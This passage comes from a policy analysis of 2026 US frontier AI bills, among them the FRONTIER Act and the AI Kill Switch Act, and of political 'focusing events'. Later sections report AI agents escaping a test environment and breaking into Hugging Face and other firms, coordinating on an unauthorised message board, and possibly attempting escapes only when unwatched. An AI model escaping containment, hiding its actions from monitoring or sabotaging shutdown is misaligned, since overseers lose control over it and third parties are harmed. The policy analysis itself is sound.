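| Independent audit | The same | What the company's internal records show | The auditor is lenient or sees too little |
| Duty triggered by a capability | A model passed a set mark in a test | Reliable test results | The test misses the ability |
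| Emergency shutdown | Officials found a grave danger, or an incident occurred | Fast, accurate facts about one model | The order comes too late or stops a harmless model |
| Approval before release | A company wants to release a model | Enough evidence to judge its safety | Useful models wait, and risky use inside the company goes on |
| Ban | Nothing | How to recognise the banned system in advance | Developers build it abroad, or just outside the definition |

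Legal instruments that apply before harm aren't always harsher than those that apply after it. A lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt a company, while a quick approval beforehand would have delayed it by only a week.

### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) combines several of these instruments. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors put the safety rules for frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

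Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, the bill is being rewritten. Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was still not out. The July text is still the only complete version. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

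That text, which is on Lori Trahan's website, divides developers into the three tiers described earlier, and each tier adds duties to the one before:

- Any frontier developer has to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer also has to register, publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and normally send officials a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.
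- A very large developer also has to hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that it focuses on a few companies and gives them one set of rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said it would spare smaller firms "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Another co-sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect, but he wanted something that could become law.

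### Liability and incident reports

Liability requires the least foresight from a legislature. Lawmakers don't have to know which precautions work, because a company that expects to pay for injuries will look for them itself. This is one reason Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, consider liability well suited to uncertainty. They are wary of safe harbours, which protect a company from lawsuits if it follows a list of approved precautions. When nobody yet knows which precautions are enough, a safe harbour can remove the company's reason to look for better ones.

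A court can only make a company pay what it has. If a model contributed to a loss of $1 trillion and its developer was worth $300 billion, the victims could recover at most 30% of the loss. This limit gives developers too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Insurance can help with smaller ones, but Weil and colleagues think it should complement clear liability, not replace it.

The FRONTIER Act has no safe harbour for developers and would leave the states' general injury laws in place, but it would protect verifiers. A victim could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it. A verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous model would owe the victims nothing, though it could lose its licence. Without this protection, few firms would take on the work, because a single mistake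 could bring a trillion-dollar claim. But the protection also removes one of the stronger reasons for a verifier to be careful.

A duty of care can work before harm as well as after it, depending on who enforces it. The proposal in the stalled talks between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and other senators would have let officials check compliance before harm. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, another 2026 federal bill, also has a duty of care, along with audits, according to the National Law Review.

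Incident reporting lets officials learn from events that hurt nobody. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft allowed 15 days. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said the Hugging Face break-in was exactly the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. The reports would be confidential, so most of the public would learn little from them. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary, without company names, from January 2028.

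The reports could also contain little detail. They must include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials may ask for more by regulation but don't have to. Critics also object that the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to investigate, which is mostly right. Officials could not summon witnesses or demand a developer's documents after an incident. They could order an extra assessment of a very large developer, and the verifier conducting it would have a right to see unredacted records. For a smaller frontier developer, officials would have to rely on what the company chose to tell them or ask the attorney general to sue.

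Employees often know about a problem first. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that whistleblowers have no avenue to report a violation. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public may report a critical safety incident in confidence. But an employee who knows that the company is ignoring its own safety plan has no such channel, and the bill doesn't stop the company from firing employees who speak up. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft did protect whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast reports that Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, so the omission may not be permanent. It still matters a good deal in a system with weak investigative powers, because an employee's tip may be the only way for officials to learn about an incident that a developer hides.

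### Safety plans and the people who check them

Publishing a safety plan lets others hold a company to what it intends to do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to write a plan, publish it and follow it. The plan would have to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the model's weights and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a risk management bill that takes a similar approach, since risk management means identifying dangers in advance and deciding how to control them.

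A company can comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it. It can also weaken a good plan, since the FRONTIER Act would let a developer make a major change first and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans, so this instrument's strength depends heavily on regulations that nobody has written.

The bill separates whether a company followed its plan from whether the plan was any good, two questions that people often conflate when they talk about audits. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares this to marking an essay, where a professor can see in a moment that a student answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument. An ordinary auditor checks whether large developers followed their plans. A licensed verifier judges whether the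 plans are good, but only for very large developers, probably about five companies.

King expects competition to keep verifiers good, because no developer wants one known to be slow or incompetent. That is a fair argument about speed and skill but a less convincing one about strictness, because the developer chooses the verifier and can replace a strict one. The bill has some protections against this. The Commerce Department would have to confirm a verifier's independence from the AI industry before licensing it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent.

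If a verifier concludes that a developer's precautions are inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. A negative opinion goes to the Commerce Department, but the text prescribes no penalty for leaving the problem unfixed. The department's regulations might add one, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Without such a rule, officials would have little to do until the danger became imminent, when the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.

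ARI pointed to the same gap when it complained that the bill leaves release decisions to the companies. Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, asked for powers to make companies close known gaps early. Trahan's November outline would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Of her proposed changes, this one would probably do the most to ensure that the verifiers' findings have consequences.

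The FRONTIER Act authorises no money for licensing and supervising the verifiers. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the register. An office without the money to hire engineers would struggle to identify lenient verifiers. Congress normally provides money in separate laws, so the lack of an appropriation is not unusual in itself. But the June draft had authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and the July bill has no similar provision.

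### Duties triggered by a measured ability

Size and computation are only rough signs of danger. A law could instead impose duties when a test shows that a model has a particular ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a hospital's software. These duties would apply before anyone was hurt, and they would cover a small dangerous model but not a harmless one, however large.

The FRONTIER Act uses this idea but leaves the details to companies. Each large developer identifies its own "risk thresholds" for judging whether a model has a potentially catastrophic capability. Two developers could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions because one had set its threshold higher. King would let a model qualify as "frontier" either by meeting the computation threshold or by scoring high enough on any of several tests that the Commerce Department chose.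 Officials could then compare developers on the same scale.

This instrument depends on good tests more than any other instrument does, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer that knows the threshold also has a reason to train a model to score just below it, which doesn't necessarily make the model safer. Officials could keep some tests secret and change them often, but companies would then find it harder to know in advance which duties will apply.

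### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination of the risk, but a final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. It takes effect at once. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final one replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with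 a new finding based on current facts for each renewal.

At the hearing, the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information for a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary picks, also decides whether the evidence is adequate. A company that loses can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and it normally stays in force during the case.

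No court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore shut down its main product for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. The secretary would have to send Congress the order within three days and couldn't repeat it without materially different facts. These limits matter, but a company whose customers can switch to a rival within hours could still lose many of them in 45 days. Letting the company ask a judge for a quick review after, say, ten days would reduce the risk of abuse without delaying the first order.

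Even without such a law, the administration used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic remove public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, so this clause would probably not have settled the June dispute.

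The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, takes a different approach to emergencies:

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Computing cost above $100 million at US cloud prices; offered to outside users; at least $500 million in revenue the year before |
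| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| What allows an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Ordinary penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $2 million a day |
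| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day |

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order under the act would have to be proportionate. Officials could first have a company limit access, cut a model's computing power or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself because the government would have no direct access to its servers.

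Each bill would let officials act in some cases the other would not cover. The Kill Switch Act would apply only after something had gone wrong, though the incident could be quite small, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Officials could use the FRONTIER Act before any incident, but only if the danger were enormous and close. Only the Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut a model down. An order to stop a model is much less useful if hospitals depend on the model and nobody has prepared a backup. Congress could sensibly combine the two bills, starting with the shutdown requirement.

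Fines may not deter the richest developers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a single $10 million fine would cost it less than a fifth of one day's revenue. The threat of prison for people who wilfully defy an order is probably the stronger deterrent.

Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He has a point, because an attack by AI agents can be over in hours, and the Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for reporting it to officials. The power would be more useful against a lasting danger, such as a model that keeps helping people attack water plants. Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal standard and stop competing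 to exceed it. Such competition works best where customers can see the difference, as with car crash ratings, but they can hardly tell which AI developer is less likely to cause a rare catastrophe.

Neither instrument can recall a model whose weights are already public. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order also covers modified versions of a suspended model and new models trained largely on its answers, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

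### Approval before release, and bans

Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. Officials can keep a model off the market without finding a danger, until the developer shows that it is safe enough. They need a standard for "safe enough" and people who can apply it, or decisions will be slow, arbitrary or a formality.

The closest federal arrangement so far is voluntary. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing the models. The review began in August, when the administration announced that it had finished the framework. Officials can now learn what a model can do before trusted partners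 get it, which they rarely could before. But the order gives them no power to block a release, and because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot judge whether they are any good.

"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. A developer deciding whether to cooperate would have noticed that, in the same month as the order, the administration forced Anthropic's models offline and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Such informal pressure can be fast, but it gives the company no hearing, deadline or stated standard, all of which a licensing law could provide.

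Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a much stricter framework, the National AI Charter Act. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. The tests fit the danger better than the charters do, because a charter approves a company, and a company that deserved one in 2027 could build something very different by 2030. Requiring votes in Congress would also make approval depend on party politics, and Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law, would have to decide on many individual firms.

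Approval before release is also limited because the most capable models may take their most dangerous actions before they are released. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A licensing law aimed at this danger would have to require approval before training or internal use, when there is much less to test.

A ban does not depend on an incident, test or finding. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have a bill to ban superintelligence. If such a law defines superintelligence by what a system can do, officials cannot be sure that a developer has broken it until the system exists. If it instead limits something they can check in advance, such as the computation used in training, it will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones that developers trained more efficiently. Supporters can reply that a rough limit is justified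 if the alternative may be extinction. That argument is strongest if other countries accept the same limit, because otherwise the work may move abroad.

Sanders's other bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), avoids the problem of definition because inspectors can identify a data centre without deciding how intelligent its software is. But a halt on construction would also affect computing for hospitals and banks, and developers could still improve models with the chips they already have.

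### Preemption of state law

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, though that law has little to do with catastrophes. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision.

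In July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption clause but removed the three-year limit. The July version would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. It would displace fewer laws than the earlier version, but for much longer. Some critics have missed the removal of the time limit. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected to the bill's three-year preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to preemption with no end date.

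The word "new" could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case California's SB 53 would remain in force, or obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case much of SB 53 would be displaced. The sponsors apparently intend the second meaning. Their July summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would displace.

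The clause on incident reporting may also be too broad. Its heading refers to "frontier AI", but its text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill's definition of an AI developer includes anyone who builds a model. If Ohio required the maker of a small diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, the maker could argue that federal law had displaced the requirement. ARI warned about this kind of effect on patients and consumers. A court might well read the clause in light of its heading and reject the maker's argument, but the drafters could prevent the dispute by adding the word "frontier" to the text.

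Timing is a more serious fault. The clause has no delayed start, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while most of the federal duties would come later:

| Provision | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws | At once |
| Federal system for incident reports | Within 180 days |
| Safety plans and audits | After one year |
| Verifiers for very large developers | One year after the first verifier with room for a client gets a licence |

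If the Commerce Department took 180 days to write the licensing rules and another six months to license the first verifier, very large developers would not need one until about two years after the law passed. For the first year, California might be unable to enforce its rules on safety plans even though no federal rule had replaced them yet. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

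A court ruling could create a similar problem, because the bill doesn't tie preemption to the duties that are meant to replace state law. If judges struck down the disclosure rules as a violation of free speech, they could leave the preemption clause in place, since courts usually try to save the rest of a law. Developers would then face neither state nor federal rules on disclosure.

Companies have a real interest in a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small firms. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is weak evidence for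 the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause because the clause mainly concerns safety reports and audits, not the many state laws on how people use AI.

In her November outline, Trahan changed the clause to a "floor", which would let states add stricter rules but not keep weaker ones. Lieu wants a floor too. Supporters of a ceiling can fairly object that a company would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. A floor would also remove the uniform rules that Republicans and the industry stood to gain, giving them much less reason to support the bill. Charlie Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption, but King quotes him as calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", so a narrower clause can evidently win over some critics without becoming a floor.

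### Keeping rules current

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule that may have become useless, but they may also fail to renew one that still works. In June 2026 a major US surveillance law lapsed after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over its renewal, though agencies expected to continue existing surveillance into 2027. Political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have also held up the long-term renewal of a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

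It therefore matters which part of a law expires. If Congress deadlocks, developers are freed from any safety duties that expire, whereas states regain the power to act if the preemption clause expires, as could have happened under the June draft. A legislature that doubts it can revisit the subject should put the end date on whichever provision would do the most damage if it stayed in place by accident. For the FRONTIER Act that is probably preemption, which lost its end date in July.

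Adjustable thresholds let officials keep up with changes in AI without a new law. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but it lets them only raise the figures, which could prevent them from covering those developers as training methods improve. King would allow the computation threshold to be raised or lowered. He would also count a developer as very large if it passed either the revenue or the spending test, instead of requiring both.

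Under the bill, an increase in the threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. The same delay could apply to reductions, since companies might object that a falling threshold would make planning impossible. Congress could also write a minimum and maximum threshold into the law, such as 10^25 and 10^27 operations, so that officials could not set it low enough to cover half the industry or high enough to exempt all of it.

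When a law sets a threshold in dollars, the amount of computation needed to reach it rises as prices fall, even if lawmakers don't change the law. The Kill Switch Act measures computation by its cost at current cloud prices. If those prices halved every two years, $100 million would buy four times as much computation after four years. The law might then exempt a model trained in 2030 that was identical to one it covered in 2026.

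Delegated rulemaking, in which a legislature sets the aim and an agency writes the detailed rules, is the most flexible of these methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to write minimum standards for safety plans within 180 days, after public comment, and review them every year. King thinks this flexibility is one of the bill's main strengths, because Congress would not have to predict which tests will make sense in five years. But an agency can also weaken rules. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge, so a secretary who opposed regulation could choose someone who agreed. Congress can limit this risk by writing a few minimum duties into the law, as the bill does with its 72-hour deadline, and leaving only the technical details to officials.

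## Responding to a warning event

In June 2026 the rules that became the FRONTIER Act were part of a discussion draft. By the end of July they were in a bill with sponsors from both parties, and one sponsor was citing break-ins by AI models as a reason to pass it. Such a break-in is a warning event, an incident, disclosure or resignation that draws sudden political attention to a danger. Political scientists call these "focusing events" and have studied why only some lead to laws.

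### How an event opens a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run through government at the same time. In the problem stream, people try to convince officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, experts and staff work on proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood. A "policy window" is the short period when a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to 1972 research that found problems and solutions often exist separately and combine unpredictably.

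Kingdon thought that most problems need a push before officials notice them, such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a politician's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, defined a narrower category, the "potential focusing event." Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. A near miss can qualify, since the definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

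*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed the leading issues in their field. Interest groups then often tried to widen the debate or contain it. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference draft, describes this as a contest over time, in which advocates hurry to attach their proposal to the event while people are alarmed, and opponents try to slow the process until people notice what the remedy would cost. Birkland concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create a policy by itself.

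Attention to an event often produces no new law. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, cite school shootings, which dominate American politics for a while but seldom change the law because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to follow repeated experience of the same problem rather than a single event. Even when a law passes, legislators may have learned very little, since many such laws just put more money into existing programmes.

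### Three disasters that led to laws

In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent. About 100 people died. No federal law had required the company to test the medicine for safety. A bill to replace the old food and drug law had been in Congress since 1933, and President Roosevelt signed a version of it in June 1938. The existing bill helped the law pass quickly, but legislators added its most important clause, which required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, only after the deaths. They did not require companies to show that a drug worked.

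Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. *The Washington Post* told her story in July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959 and already had a bill when the story appeared. President Kennedy signed a much-changed version that October, without Kefauver's plan to lower prices by making companies share their patents. The law is best known for requiring proof that a drug works, which would not have stopped thalidomide, an effective sedative. Other parts addressed the danger more directly, such as ending the rule that let a new drug go on sale if officials failed to object in time.

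In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. DeLeo and colleagues note that the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress. The deadlock was partly about whether a federal law on oil spills should displace stricter state laws, an issue similar to the current dispute over AI. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let states keep their stricter laws.

| Event | Time from public alarm to law | What Congress already had | What the law left out |
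|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | About 8 months | A bill first introduced in 1933 | Proof that a drug works |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Under 3 months | A 1961 bill, largely about prices | The measures to lower prices |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Nearly 17 months | Bills it had debated for over a decade | A quick end to single-hulled tankers, some of which could sail until 2015 |

Congress already had a bill before the event in all three cases, but these are well-known successes, so they can't show how often an alarm and a ready bill fail to produce a law. The harm was also obvious in each case, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. Thalidomide is the closest comparison, because Americans were reacting mainly to something that had nearly happened to them.

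### July 2026: the break-in

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation for which it had deliberately left safeguards off. These dates come from *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

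On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release. Two days later, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the disclosure when they introduced the Kill Switch Act, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. But bills of this kind usually take more than two days to write, so all three were probably well advanced before the disclosure.

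The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the June draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan has 21 July in its file name, and the bill text on Trahan's website has a print time of 10:56 a.m. on 22 July. The sponsors may have made late changes because of the break-in. During those seven weeks, they cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, but the documents don't show exactly when.

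A bill on AI incident reporting was already in committee. A single Republican had introduced it on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). In July, the House passed its annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212. It includes a provision for an AI incident reporting programme and whistleblower protection inside the Pentagon, but that provision would not require OpenAI to report a break-in at another company.

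On 31 July, dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate. Trahan wanted hearings and action on the FRONTIER Act "when Congress returns" from its summer recess, which lasted until mid-September.

### September 2026: the resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. He had worked there for four months and gave up his shares, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). The Straits Times reported that he had spent three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the decade ended. At least two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed.

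Coxon's post prompted more members of Congress to speak than the break-in had. On 9 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency, Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China. Josh Hawley told Sam Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman with questions about it.

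On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to increase their models' abilities more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. President Trump rejected the idea two days later. The House had only a few days left before a six-week election break, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres.

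Proposals from these months differ a good deal in how much work lay behind them:

| Status | Proposal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted before OpenAI's admission | AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced 25 June |
| | FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, introduced 23 July |
| Probably drafted before it | Warner's bill on testing models | Introduced 21 July |
| | AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July |
| Presented as a response to the break-in | Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in early September |
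| Announced first, introduced later | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September, introduced later that month |
| Under negotiation, with no published text in mid-September | Senate bill from Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | A revision of a 2023 bill |
| Ideas without a bill on 9 September | New agency, special session, talks with China | 9 September |

The clearest case of a bill that followed the break-in is the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Sabin (2026) reported it in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* on 3 September, six weeks after OpenAI's admission. The bill would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for organisations on tracking and controlling their AI agents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, so his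 warning can't have prompted it.

After the House left, the executives agreed to the voluntary accord with Trump, and Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The day before the hearing, a legal group sued OpenAI in California, asking a court to bar the company's agents from accessing outside computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

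None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Congress had not finished the defence bill.

### How the law would classify the break-in

The FRONTIER Act was only a bill in July 2026, but California's SB 53 was already in force. Both list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, though SB 53 counts two of them only if they result in injury.

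| Kind of incident | What the agents did | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights | The published accounts don't describe this | Not on this ground | Not on this ground |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | They injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion | Not on this ground | Not on this ground |
| Loss of control | They escaped a test environment and entered other companies' systems | Probably reportable | Not reportable, since nobody was hurt |
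| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls | Depends on what the agents hid from OpenAI | Reportable if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same test |

The entry for loss of control depends on how officials interpret a phrase that the bill leaves undefined. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and asks Congress to write that definition into the bill. This would be clearer, but it might encourage bad training practices. Officials would see fewer reports if a developer trained a model not to attempt escapes, but also if it accidentally trained the model to attempt them only when nobody was watching.

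OpenAI might rely on the exception for tests under the fourth heading. The exception would probably not apply, because both texts exclude deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. It is harder to decide whether the agents deceived anyone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Getting around a control is not always deception, and a lawyer would need the agents' records to argue either way.

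The break-in fell far below both laws' numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, but both definitions of catastrophic risk cover this kind of event, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An official could argue that similar agents might foreseeably do $1 billion of damage next time, and OpenAI could answer that it had since restored its safeguards. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be even harder to justify, because the danger would have to be imminent and this attack was over.

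Mandatory reports might not have informed the public any sooner. If OpenAI first understood the incident on 21 July, the federal deadline would have been 24 July and California's, if the deception test was met, 5 August. OpenAI had told the public before either date. If it knew earlier, officials could have learned of the incident before 21 July under a federal deadline, but in confidence. Both texts also allow members of the public to report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. Its co-founder suspected a frontier lab because of the attack's sophistication, according to Gokmen (2026), in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*, but the company did not know which one.

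California has other ways to learn about such problems. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their published safety plans must also describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. Both duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first yearly summary, without company names, is due from January 2027.

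### Alarm, panic and ready drafts

In September 2026, Warner said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation*, which quotes him, also cites Congress's quick action in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Those cases support him only partly. In both, the losses were large, visible and growing, and the president wanted Congress to act, whereas Trump was calling the danger of AI a hoax when Warner spoke.

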